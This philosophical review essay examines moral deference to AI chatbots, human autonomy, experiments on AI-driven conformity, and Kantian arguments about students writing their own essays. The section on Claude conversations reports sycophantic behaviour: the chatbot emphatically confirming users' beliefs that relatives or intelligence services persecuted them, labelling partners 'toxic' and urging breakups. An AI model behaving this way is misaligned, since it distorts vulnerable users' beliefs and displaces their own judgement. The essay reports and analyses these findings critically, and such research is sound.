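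This is compatible with the argument about understanding, which implies that Susan's action falls short of the ideal but not that a better one was open to her. In earlier work that Sliwa quotes, Hills called it "unacceptable" for a mature adult to refuse to think moral questions through. In her milder 2013 survey, she says that some people should practise making their own judgements, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. It seems reasonable to add that the case for deferring grows with the harm that a mistake would do to other people. Someone deciding whether to forgive an old insult can reasonably risk a mistake and learn from it.

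### A wise friend and a chatbot

Now suppose that Susan asks a chatbot instead, gets the same verdict and steps in. The argument about understanding applies equally to both cases, because in each Susan has a correct verdict but doesn't see what separates bullying from teasing. Anyone who finds the chatbot version worse needs another reason.

Reliability is one candidate, though it doesn't rule out chatbots in principle. Sliwa thinks we can trust an adviser on a moral question if we have seen them judge well before, if someone we trust recommends them, or if they answer related questions sensibly. Susan could also ask the chatbot a few related questions.

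But Susan asked for advice because she feared she was biased, and the chatbot has only her description of the situation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models agreed with users who were wrong. If she describes the pranks as her friends would, the chatbot may repeat her bias in more confident prose. She could mislead the wise friend in the same way, but that friend may know the people involved or have seen the pranks.

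It may also be harder for Susan to tell whose values produced the chatbot's answer. Howell compares a priest who shares a churchgoer's values to a calculator, because the priest only works out what those values imply for a hard case. Deferring to such a priest troubles Howell less than taking on a new basic value because somebody else holds it. A person who asks a chatbot what to do might be doing either.

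None of this counts against Susan using the chatbot to help her think. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that a listener can gain moral understanding from testimony if the exchange is cooperative rather than merely deferential. Susan could have such an exchange with her friend, or perhaps with a chatbot, by asking what makes a prank cruel and testing the answer on other pranks.

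### How AI advice shifts moral judgements

Experiments on moral advice have no answer key, so they measure whether the advice changes people's judgements rather than whether it makes them right. Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT's moral advice influenced people's judgements even though the advice was inconsistent. According to *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), people in that research also underestimated the influence and believed they had judged independently.

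Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, but the finding shows two things that the case for responsible deference requires. The adviser must be consistent, because one that contradicts itself is not the better judge Enoch has in mind. The person must also notice that she is following advice, because otherwise she can't have decided that the adviser was worth following.

Venerina and colleagues compared AI advice with pressure from other people by adapting Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. They randomly assigned 165 people in Russia to four groups and gave everyone 18 trolley-problem dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group answered alone. In the other three, participants first heard someone or something else answer, and on 12 of the dilemmas the researchers chose an answer that went against common moral opinion.

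- In the human group, each participant joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answer.
- In the plain AI group, participants heard a synthetic voice give its choice. They believed it was an autonomous AI, but an experimenter was playing recordings.
- In the reasoning AI group, the voice added a sentence or two of justification, for instance that one option "preserves more lives".

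The researchers scored conformity on an index where lower numbers mean more conformity. The human group averaged 1.12, the reasoning AI group 1.23 and the plain AI group 1.56. The plain AI clearly had less influence than the other two, and the difference between the reasoning AI and the human majority could easily be due to chance. With about 40 people in each group, however, the true difference could be as large as the one between the two AIs, so the experiment doesn't establish that the reasoning AI and the human majority are equally influential.

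The index is also a problem because the paper describes it as the distance from answers derived from the group that worked alone, yet counts closeness to those answers as conformity. People who answer like those who had no adviser would normally seem less influenced. The ranking makes sense only if the reference answers were really the scripted ones. The paper doesn't report how often each group adopted the scripted answers, which would have settled the question.

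Another result, which doesn't depend on the index, comes from asking participants to answer aloud and then privately on a form. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the reasoning AI group and 0.8% in the plain AI group. Many people apparently went along with the human majority in public without agreeing, but participants seem to have felt little need to do this with the AI. Venerina and colleagues infer that people in the reasoning AI group had really changed their minds, and that such changes may last. They didn't test anyone again later, so they have some evidence that people changed their minds but none that the changes last.

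Even a real change of mind is not necessarily deference. The actors gave no reasons, so people who gave the same short justifications as the AI might have been just as persuasive, or more so. A participant who heard that an option would save more lives, and found that decisive, had weighed a reason. Others may have been impressed by a voice that sounded like a philosopher's. One participant in the reasoning AI group agreed that the AI knew more about morality, but felt that the decision was entirely their own.

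Covaci's distinction suggests a way to tell relying on the AI's reason from deferring to the AI. The researchers could have told participants afterwards that the reason was mistaken, for example that the option would not save more lives. People who had relied on the reason should then abandon the verdict, while people who had deferred would tend to keep it.

### What people want from a moral adviser

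In November 2026, Park and colleagues reported an experiment in which the most popular kind of adviser was one who shared participants' values but disagreed with them about what to do. If participants had mainly wanted verdicts to adopt, or confirmation of what they already thought, they would probably have had little use for such an adviser.

The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, first filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots. In one, the choice was between going to a close friend's birthday party and staying home to prepare for a work presentation. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, the replies were as follows:

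- Go, because being there shows that you care (shares her conclusion and her reasons).
- Go, because it will strengthen your reputation (shares only her conclusion).
- Stay home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself (shares only her reasons).

Across eight dilemmas, participants chose which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision. They picked the one that shared only its reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both reasons and a conclusion 31% of the time, and the one that shared only its conclusion 29% of the time. The preference for reasons alone was modest.

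Park and colleagues' study suggests that many people want advice that helps them think, which even critics of moral deference accept. But the researchers inferred each person's conclusion from the questionnaire and didn't ask what she would do. Someone who values friendship above achievement might still stay home to prepare, in which case the chatbot classed as disagreeing with her would have agreed. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants reconsidered anything, because they measured only which adviser people chose.

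The preference faded when participants imagined giving the same chatbots work to do. They could now also choose no chatbot at all.

| Role | Chose no chatbot | Shares both | Shares only conclusion | Shares only reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise on a personal matter | 11% | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Advise on a matter affecting others | 13% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Draft a reply to a friend | 27% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
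| Act on a personal matter | 37% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Act on a matter affecting others | 40% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

The last three columns show shares of only the choices in which people picked a chatbot. Once the chatbots had a job to do, people did not reliably pick any type more often than the others. Participants had not seen how the chatbots would handle these new tasks, which may explain part of the change.

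Refusals rose with the chatbot's control, from 12% when it would give advice to 38% when it would act. They depended little on who would be harmed by a mistake. Participants were almost as willing to let a chatbot screen job applicants or moderate an online forum as to let it handle an apology. Those with stronger preferences between competing values were more likely to refuse advice or a draft, perhaps because they already knew what they thought.

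Letting an AI act also raises a moral problem that taking its advice does not. Park and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that delegation can shift accountability and change how ethically people behave. A person who defers to an AI's advice knows the verdict and could still reject it. A manager who has an AI reject job applicants may never learn that one of them had a two-year gap in employment because she was nursing her father, and so may never consider whether it was fair to hold the gap against her.

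## Is a person who defers less of an agent?

The manager who has an AI reject job applicants still makes one decision herself, which is to let the AI do it. Whether the rejections are also her own acts depends on what it takes to be an agent. One argument concludes that deferring makes a person less of one:

1. To be an agent is to act on one's own reasons.
2. A person who defers acts on the machine's verdict, not on her own reasons.
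3. So deferring diminishes her agency.

The first premise depends on what makes a reason one's own. Having thought of it unaided can't be the test, because people learn most of their reasons from others. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) instead examines what lets a changed view remain a person's own rather than one imposed on her. A man who looks out of the window and concludes that it is raining has changed his mind because of something outside him, and nobody thinks the new belief is any less his.

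"Agent" can also mean either someone who gets things done or someone who governs what she does by her own values. Philosophers usually call the second autonomy. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* warns that the two can conflict, since people can lose agency by refusing AI help and autonomy by accepting it. Suppose a man has a week to choose among sixty health insurance plans. If he compares them all himself, he may miss the deadline and end up uninsured. If he takes the plan an AI picks, he is insured, but the AI has decided how much a low premium matters compared with a wide choice of doctors. Deferring makes him more of an agent in the first sense, so the argument works better as a claim about autonomy.

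The second premise is false as it stands, because a person may have her own good reason to defer, which is that the machine is more likely to be right. Choosing whom to trust, when done for good reasons, is an exercise of agency, and Zagzebski regards it as part of governing oneself. A patient who compares surgeons' records and picks one is still running her own life, even though someone else performs the operation.

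But this holds only while she can tell when to stop trusting. If she would go back to the same surgeon however many operations went wrong, her careful choice years ago does little to make today's decision hers. To keep control, she must be able to find out about failures and recognise them, and she must be willing to leave. She can do this without being able to do the surgeon's job, just as someone who can't mend a car can tell that it won't start. Supervising an adviser is harder when bad advice looks just like good advice, as it often does with a chatbot. The second premise is therefore true of some people who defer and false of others, even if they accept the same advice.

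### Capacity, exercise and conditions

Autonomy, in the sense that matters here, is governing one's life by values and reasons one has reflected on and accepts. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, divide it into several dimensions, and three of them are useful for sorting out cases:

- **Capacity:** being able to form values, weigh reasons and resist an impulse.
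- **Exercise:** actually doing so.
- **Supporting conditions:** the information, money, legal rights and real alternatives that people need in order to do it.

A retired man is deciding where to live. If he can weigh being near his daughter against staying near his friends, he has the capacity. If he asks an app and moves wherever it suggests, he still has the capacity but doesn't exercise it. If he thinks hard but the app has hidden every flat that doesn't earn a commission, he exercises his capacity under bad conditions.

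Laitinen and Sahlgren think that someone who has the capacity to govern themselves but never uses it lacks part of autonomy. Kant's word for such a life is heteronomy, being governed by something other than oneself. His examples include blindly obeying authority, acting on one's desires without caring whether one ought to, and choosing arbitrarily. So a man who ignores the app and moves to the first town he likes the look of may be no more autonomous than one who follows its advice. Arguments about deference tend to compare it with careful thought, but people who don't defer often don't think carefully either.

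Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that autonomy also involves respect from others and self-respect. People are born with only the potential to govern themselves, and they develop it partly because others treat them as capable of it. A girl whose family always tells her that she can't decide things may come to believe it. The right to respect has to rest on people's capacities, including undeveloped ones, because if only those who already led autonomous lives had the right, the girl would have no grounds to complain that her family had kept her from leading one.

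On this account, software can't respect or disrespect anybody, because it isn't a moral agent and has no duties. Laitinen and Sahlgren propose that "ought-to-be" norms apply to it instead. For example, a clock ought to keep the right time, but the duty to make and maintain it properly belongs to people. Similarly, an app ought not to manipulate its users, and the people who design and deploy it have the corresponding duties.

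### Autonomy in one domain

A person can lose autonomy in one area of life and keep it in others. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) defines domain-specific autonomy as the capacity for self-governed action within a particular area of skill, such as diagnosing patients or approving loans. Its two components are competence, the ability to make informed judgements in that area, and authenticity, which requires that the values a person applies there are really her own.

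Losing a skill by relying on AI doesn't always matter. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be better able to build what she wants. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

Competence can suffer through loss of skill, but also because AI systems rarely show signs of failing. A radiologist running an MRI scan can see when the patient isn't holding his breath, and she pauses because she knows the image will be inaccurate. An AI's wrong classification usually looks the same as a right one, so its user lacks the warning she needs to know when to stop trusting it.

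The threat to authenticity is that a person's values may shift without her noticing. People's values change all the time, and there is little agreement about which changes are authentic. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change can be authentic only if the person is able to become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is.

In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. Those people were more likely to write posts that favoured the assistant's side, and to give similar opinions when asked afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. In a study by Vicente and Matute (2023), people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept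 making the same kind of errors after the researchers removed the AI.

These experiments show that an AI can influence people without their noticing, and that the influence can continue after they stop using it. They don't show that people's values drift over years. Buijsman and colleagues propose that only as a hypothesis, and mistakes about medical images aren't changes in values.

The proposed condition may also be too weak to support the complaint. The writers in Jakesch's experiment could presumably have become aware of the influence if told about it, so the shift in their opinions might count as acceptable. A stricter condition, that people must notice each change, would rule out most of what children learn from their parents. Perhaps the condition should be that the person would still accept the change once she knew how it came about. Someone may be pleased to learn that she picked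 up her love of hiking from her father, but she probably won't be pleased to learn that a company set her assistant to praise its products.

Buijsman and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- Warn users when a case is unlike the data the system learned from, or when there is relevant evidence that it can't take into account.
- Give the person and the AI separate tasks, instead of making the person check the AI's work.
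- Have people practise regularly without the AI.
- Add "positive friction", small interruptions that prompt people to reflect on what they are doing and why.
- Adapt the system to its user's values, so that she doesn't end up adapting to its values.

The second has the best evidence. In a Swedish breast cancer study, one radiologist and an AI each read the scans independently, and the hospital followed up if either raised a concern. This detected cancer better than the usual two radiologists and took less radiologist time, and the radiologist kept using her skill as before. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the warnings and the friction need more testing.

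The last two safeguards can work against each other. An assistant that adapts to a woman's values won't quietly replace them, but it may never give her a reason to examine them. Some people would welcome more challenge. The chatbot that participants chose most often in Park and colleagues' study shared their values but reached a different conclusion.

### The personal despot

Giving up autonomy in one domain can be worthwhile. The philosopher James Griffin imagined someone who could give it up in every domain by letting a benevolent personal despot make all her decisions. The despot would make her happier than she could make herself. Griffin thought she would have good reason to refuse, because people value running their own lives even when they run them badly.

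*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines an AI far more intelligent than today's that offers to relieve people of the fatigue of making decisions. They become "happy slaves" who let it choose their dinner, votes, partners and jobs. According to the paper, such people could no longer determine their own goals, and their lives would lose any coherent meaning.

Philosophers explain the reason to refuse in different ways. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, treats autonomy as one component of well-being. On this view, the despot's subject is happier but worse off in at least one respect, and a large enough gain elsewhere might still make the offer worth accepting. Wall notes that many people think autonomy also has a value that doesn't depend on our interests. This is why a doctor must respect a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even if the treatment would be best for her.

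The medical example is a strong reason not to impose a despot on anyone, but it is less clearly a reason not to choose one, since a patient who tells her doctor "you decide" is also making a choice about her own treatment.

A further explanation is that a despot has power over his subjects whether or not he uses it badly. On Philip Pettit's account of freedom, people who have a master are unfree, even if he gives them great latitude. Pettit's view explains why it wouldn't help much if the despot always happened to choose what his subject would have chosen. He could stop tomorrow, and she could do nothing about it.

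Now suppose she could dismiss the despot whenever she liked. The offer is far less alarming, and closer to what chatbot users have, since they can close the app. But the right to dismiss an adviser is little help to someone who can't tell when to use it. After twenty years without making a decision, she might have no idea what she would want instead.

### Chatbots that obey

The opposite worry is that chatbots harm people by obeying them. *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* (Rini, 2023) starts from Kant's idea that an autonomous person governs her choices by reasons rather than impulse. It then draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched boys playing marbles. Piaget found that boys who helped make and adjust the rules followed them much better than younger boys, who saw the rules as imposed by others.

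Piaget concluded that autonomy develops only between people who have to justify themselves to each other. Rini applies this to people who give orders as well as those who receive them. A father who can always say "because I told you so" never has to consider whether his demand is reasonable, so he turns his whims directly into commands. For this reason, Rini calls young children an "autonomy trap", which wise parents escape by gradually giving their children more of a say.

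Chatbots never grow up in this way. They talk like people, but their makers design them to follow instructions, and they sometimes apologise for correct answers. Rini expects years of such conversations to weaken people's control over themselves.

Piaget's observations of children playing marbles give only indirect support to this prediction. The children were given rules, so the claim about people who give orders rests on his theory. Giving orders to washing machines doesn't seem to harm people, so Rini's argument depends on chatbots being different because they seem like people. That is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by giving some people a compliant assistant and others an argumentative one, then comparing their self-control some months later.

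Rini's remedy is to treat chatbots as if they were autonomous, although they aren't. Users should ask for their opinions, invite them to disagree and demand explanations. Rini thinks people can do this while staying on guard against manipulation by whoever controls the chatbot, as they already do with salespeople. But asking for reasons isn't enough on its own. Shaw and Nave's faulty chatbot gave a short justification with every wrong answer, and most people who consulted it adopted the answer.

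### Three cases

A driver in a strange city follows a navigation app without thinking about the route. She hardly exercises her autonomy over it, and in time she may lose the capacity to find her own way. But she chose where to go and why, and she will notice if she arrives in the wrong place. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Who's in Charge?* about people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately or to judge or act by their own values. The case would change if the app secretly sent her past shops that had paid for the traffic, because the route would then serve a purpose she had never accepted.

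Suppose a hospital system warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor who starts treatment simply because the alert appeared doesn't use her own judgement about this patient. That may be sensible when treatment is urgent, provided somebody tracks how often the alerts are wrong.

A doctor can also follow a system without deferring to it. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that uses patients' records of medicine purchases to estimate whether they might be addicted to opioids. The records can include painkillers bought for pets. A doctor may learn that a patient's suspicious purchases were for his dog, and conclude that he isn't addicted. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises can get a reputation as overprescribers, and risk their licences and even prosecution. If she refuses him the drug to protect herself,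 she still has the capacity to judge for herself and has used it. The conditions she works under stop her from acting on her judgement, so advising her to think for herself wouldn't help.

A woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her partner. Any answer has to weigh, for example, his unreliability against their ten years together, and how much each matters depends on her values. If she takes the verdict on trust, she hands over more of her own judgement than the driver did. The conditions for deferring are also worse, because the chatbot has heard only her side and she may never find out whether the advice was good. She could instead use it to work out which of her complaints she would still mind in five years and then decide for herself, which would be exercising her autonomy with some help.

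### What people hand over to Claude

Sharma and three colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four are at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Deference alone doesn't count as disempowerment, since adults sometimes have good reason to follow an authority.

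A transcript rarely shows a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had AI models read the conversations to protect privacy. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For values, severe meant that a user systematically handed moral judgement to the AI. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written.

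| What users may have ceded | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Values | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common kind, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

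Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

In many of the conversations where people handed over value judgements, they asked questions such as "am I wrong" and Claude judged someone they knew. According to summaries of the severe cases, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, and the users accepted this without reasoning independently. Where people handed over actions, the most common pattern was for Claude to write the whole message for them, often a romantic one. Some people who sent these messages regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

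Claude most often threatened to distort users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought. Some users asked it to confirm that family members or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude did so emphatically. These users were deferring to a machine that was largely following their lead, so worries about obeying chatbots and about being obeyed by them can apply to the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues also found users who made Claude call them "Master", which is close to what Rini feared. They found these users by accident while looking for people who submitted to the AI, so their figures don't show how common such users are.

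The rates are rough. The researchers report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. The count of actual harm is probably too low, because signs of harm appear only if the user returns to the same conversation and says something that reveals it. A woman who left her partner on Claude's advice and regretted it a year later would not be counted. The researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so they couldn't tell whether people were becoming less able to decide for themselves. Users of other chatbots may also behave differently.

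In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret got a much lower share. But where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, ratings were again above average, presumably because users didn't know the beliefs were false. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but different people may have been leaving ratings.

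The ratings matter because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. To see what such training might encourage, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies by how much people would like them. They used 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. Training on such scores would therefore probably do little to change how often a chatbot takes over its users' decisions.

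## The duty to think for oneself

The users who let Claude decide whether their partners were "toxic" gave up some control over an important question. People are free to give up many things that are good for them, so these users didn't necessarily do anything wrong. But Kant thought that letting others do one's thinking could be a moral failing, and several philosophers have recently used his argument to claim that some AI users wrong themselves.

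### Minority

In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant defines enlightenment as a person's emergence from "self-incurred minority". Minority (in German, *Unmündigkeit*, the state of being under age) is the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from another. It is self-incurred when the person has enough understanding but lacks the resolve or courage to use it. A small child whose parents decide what she eats is not to blame for her minority, but a grown man is to blame for his if he could think about his diet and leaves the decision to others because he finds it tiresome.

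Kant blames laziness and cowardice for people's failure to think for themselves, and he recognises that it is pleasant to let others do the thinking. A man who has a book to understand for him, a pastor to have a conscience for him and a doctor to choose his diet need not trouble himself. Kant has him reason, "I need not think, if only I can pay." Many people now use one chatbot for understanding, moral guidance and dietary advice.

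In Kant's account, "guardians" make matters worse by keeping people in a kind of baby walker and warning them how dangerous it would be to walk alone. The danger is small, since people would learn after a few falls, but the warnings frighten most of them out of trying. Eventually they grow fond of their minority and really can't use their own understanding, because nobody ever let them practise. Kant's only evidence for this prediction that the skill won't develop without practice is his own observation.

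Kant allows a person to postpone enlightenment for a time in matters he ought to know about, but says that renouncing it violates "the sacred right of humanity". A woman who lets an AI choose her pension fund because her mother is dying, and means to look into it next year, is postponing enlightenment, while a man who decides never again to work out a moral question for himself is renouncing it.

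Freyenhagen (2026), in *Enlightening*, points out that the passage about guardians fits poorly with the claim that minority is people's own fault. His main criticism is that Kant, as an author, becomes a guardian too, which makes the essay covertly authoritarian. Kant contrasts a few independent thinkers with the "great masses", and he must count himself among the few, or his readers would have little reason to listen to him. Kant's acquaintance Johann Georg Hamann made a similar complaint in a letter in December 1784. Kant had also written that the "entire fair sex" regarded thinking for themselves as dangerous, and Hamann remarked that his own three daughters would not put up with such sneers.

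Fleischacker (2015), in *Kant's Enlightenment*, reads the essay as more egalitarian. On his reading, Kant thinks everybody can become enlightened and doesn't think scholars can hand enlightenment down. Kant singles out scholars' freedom to publish because censorship threatened them when he was writing.

Even if Freyenhagen is right that Kant was condescending, Kant could still be correct that people ought to think for themselves. The criticism matters more for deciding whom to blame. If an employer requires its staff to draft every report with an AI and allows ten minutes for each, it is unfair to blame "laziness" when they stop thinking about what they write. They may still have a duty to think, but the employer has made it much harder to fulfil.

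### What Kant lets people take on trust

Kant did not expect people to work everything out alone. Fleischacker, drawing on Axel Gelfert's study of Kant's lectures on logic, reports that Kant ranked other people's testimony alongside perception as a source of knowledge about the world. A person who has never left home can know from testimony that Rome exists. Testimony and perception can both mislead, so we should use both critically.

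Kant was strict about accepting truths of reason on someone else's word. Someone who accepts a theorem because a mathematician says it is true doesn't understand it the way someone who has followed the proof does. Kant was even stricter about morality, where he thought that accepting a verdict merely on authority was a moral failing as well as an intellectual one.

This makes the doctor an odd example, since medicine is an empirical science. Baumann (2022), in *Enlightenment as Perfection, Perfection as Enlightenment?*, is puzzled that Kant objects to following medical advice. Fleischacker's explanation is that a diet involves the patient's values as well as medical facts. A doctor can say what salt does to the arteries, but the patient must decide how much pleasure to give up for a longer life. If he later blames the doctor for that decision, he shirks responsibility for it.

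Fleischacker adds that, even on matters of fact, choosing authorities for good reasons is a way of thinking for oneself, which is close to Zagzebski's view. Schulting (2024), in *Maturity, Freedom of Thought, and Emancipation*, similarly holds that information may come from anywhere, but each person remains responsible for accepting it as true. On these readings, Kant would not object to asking a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol, provided the user has some reason to think it reliable about chemistry.

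Thinking for oneself can also leave a person knowing less. Baumann gives the example of Einstein, who thought hard about quantum mechanics and rejected the standard view. If that view is right, he missed a truth that others learned by taking the physicist Niels Bohr's word for it. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) describes a general tension between thinking for oneself and caring about the truth, since the best way to reach the truth is often to rely on somebody else's thinking. So a duty to think for oneself needs a basis other than getting the right answer.

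### The argument about student essays

In *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, Aylsworth and Castro (2024) look for that basis in Kant's idea of humanity. They discuss university essays in which a student has to weigh reasons for or against a debatable conclusion, such as that eating meat is wrong.

They find the usual reasons for banning chatbots inadequate. The charge of cheating disappears if the university changes its rules. Losing a skill isn't always bad, since few people are worse off for being unable to churn butter. The slogan "writing is thinking" is true but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why this kind of thinking is worth doing. A satisfactory reason would have to identify something valuable for its own sake, show that it is valuable, and show that writing essays promotes it especially well. They illustrate the last requirement with an example from the philosopher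 Mark Schroeder, in which eating your car would supply some nutrients but that is hardly a reason to eat it.

Their own argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone has a duty to cultivate their humanity, because it is valuable for its own sake.
2. If you have a duty to cultivate something, come across a good and unique opportunity to do so, and have no good reason to pass it up, you ought to take it.
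3. Writing your own humanities papers is such an opportunity.
4. So you ought to write your own humanities papers.

The first premise relies on three features of humanity's value. It is objective, meaning that everyone has reason to respect it, whatever they want. It is unconditional, so nobody loses it by behaving badly. And, as Kant says of dignity, it has no equivalent, so no amount of pleasure can make up for giving it up.

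To show that the value is objective, Aylsworth and Castro adapt an argument from the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Suppose a man denies that humanity is valuable. If someone asks him why, he will offer reasons, and to do that he must use the capacity whose value he denies. They conclude that he endorses its value even while denying it.

This shows only that he can't do without the capacity, but Kantians need to show that it has a worth beyond all price. He can't argue without breathing either, and nobody infers that breath has such worth. Kantians can reply that breathing merely keeps him alive, whereas weighing reasons is how he decides what is worth anything. That makes the capacity special, but he might still think it reasonable to give up a little of it for a much easier life.

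We need a further argument to get from valuing humanity to cultivating it. We can respect a painting by leaving it alone, and Aylsworth and Castro agree that Kant doesn't ask us to produce as much humanity as possible, for instance by having more children. But they argue that our conduct must express respect for humanity. A person who neglects her talents makes herself less able to pursue whatever ends she later chooses, and so shows disregard for her capacity to choose them. Baumann is more cautious about Kant's duty to perfect oneself, and calls its justification a "construction site" for present-day Kantians.

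### How can a flexible duty apply to Tuesday's essay?

Kant calls the duty to cultivate oneself an imperfect duty, which means that people must adopt the goal but have room to decide how and when to pursue it. The philosopher Thomas Hill writes that such a duty requires us to do something sometimes and to some extent. A student might therefore say that she can put off cultivating her humanity until next term.

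Aylsworth and Castro answer with a test they call "if not now, when". They take an example from David Velleman, who imagines a man who keeps fit by swimming on the two mornings a week when the pool is open to the public. One morning he wakes up on time with nothing else to do, but he doesn't feel like facing the cold water. Velleman thinks that if this is reason enough for him to stay in bed, he was never committed to swimming. Likewise, a student who passes up an excellent chance to develop her judgement merely because a chatbot is easier shows that she hasn't really adopted the goal of developing it.

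They consider the humanities essay an excellent chance to think for oneself. Students have just reached the age at which they must choose a career and a way of life, and they usually have more time to think than they will later. They also have a teacher to comment on their reasoning. A student who has to respond to *Animal Liberation*, Peter Singer's book against the mistreatment of animals, might change what she eats for the rest of her life. If ChatGPT writes the response, she may pass the course without asking herself whether she should change her diet. People also pass up rare chances to improve at chess or riding, but those skills don't help them decide which goals are worth having.

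The third premise holds only if the assignment makes students weigh reasons and the teacher reads their work carefully. A student whose essay will get a mark but no comments has much less reason to write it herself. Aylsworth and Castro accept this, and conclude that administrators and legislators have duties too, because teachers can't give useful comments without enough time and support. They also accept that discussions or oral exams might do as much good as essays.

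At the start, they say students have moral reasons not to use a chatbot, but by the end they call passing up the opportunity "morally impermissible". The stronger version is hard to reconcile with an imperfect duty. Velleman's swimmer could skip one cold morning, swim on all the others, and still keep fit. Similarly, a student who writes nine essays and hands the tenth to ChatGPT out of boredom has cultivated her judgement to some extent. If the duty forbids even that, it leaves her very little freedom. The argument works better against students who routinely hand over their essays.

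### Why spelling and street names don't count

London taxi drivers must memorise 25,000 streets to get a licence, but drivers with GPS manage without this knowledge. Aylsworth and Castro don't think people wrong themselves by leaving street names to a phone, and they don't object to software that corrects spelling or reminds people of appointments. These skills are useful, but a person can lack them all and still ask whether her desires fit her idea of a good life. Aylsworth and Castro place that kind of reflection at the core of humanity.

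Preliterate Greeks passed on the 12,109 lines of the *Odyssey* from memory. Writing probably weakened people's memories, as Plato's Socrates feared, but it let them record far more than anyone could remember. On the same grounds, Aylsworth and Castro see nothing wrong with having ChatGPT write the summary of a conference trip for an expenses claim.

They also distinguish students from experts. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen can improve by studying with a computer because he mastered the game first. If he had let a computer play for him as a boy, he would have had nothing to build on.

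More controversially, they would ban chatbots from some assignments even for small jobs such as rephrasing an awkward sentence. They argue that small uses provide cover for large ones, and that people are good at deceiving themselves about which is which. This argument about temptation has less force against someone who writes her own essay, asks a chatbot for the best objections to it, and then answers them. She weighs more reasons than she would have alone.

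### Sticker's objections and the reply

Sticker (2026), in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, is sympathetic to applying Kant's rule to AI but criticises this way of doing it. He objects that the argument uses "humanity" ambiguously and would absurdly require every student to specialise in the humanities. He would rather apply the rule to the people whom AI companies and employers use. Aylsworth and Castro (2026) defend their argument against these objections in *Using AI, Using Humanity*.

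The objection about ambiguity has some basis in the original paper. Aylsworth and Castro define humanity as the capacity to set and pursue ends, and use the word interchangeably with "autonomy", though they acknowledge that Kant used "autonomy" only for moral self-government. They need this broad definition to say that every person has humanity and that nobody can forfeit it. But when they explain why essays matter and street names don't, they rely on something narrower, the ability to examine one's own values.

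On the broad definition, route-finding should count for something, because a driver who can't find her way is less able to pursue her ends. The narrow definition excludes it, but then the first premise holds only if examining one's values has supreme worth. A farmer who works as his parents did and has never questioned it still sets and pursues ends all day, and Aylsworth and Castro surely don't want to say that he has less dignity than a philosophy student.

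They could answer that dignity belongs to the capacity, which the farmer has in full, while the duty is to develop its most important part. That is reasonable, but it means that the worth of humanity doesn't determine how much reflection people owe themselves, and the farmer might owe himself very little more than he already does.

The objection about specialising depends on the second premise. A philosophy degree offers dozens of good opportunities to examine one's values, and a student who chooses engineering passes up nearly all of them. She needs a good reason to do so, and wanting to build bridges seems to be one. An imperfect duty leaves her free to pursue that ambition and to cultivate her judgement in other ways.

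This avoids the absurd conclusion but creates a new difficulty. If her interest in bridges excuses her from a whole degree's worth of philosophy essays, perhaps it also excuses her from the single essay in her compulsory ethics course, which is due the day before her structural mechanics exam. A defender could say that the ethics course may be the only one that ever asks her to examine her values, so she can't easily do without it. The duty not to use ChatGPT would then weigh most heavily on students who take the fewest humanities courses, which is surprising but not absurd.

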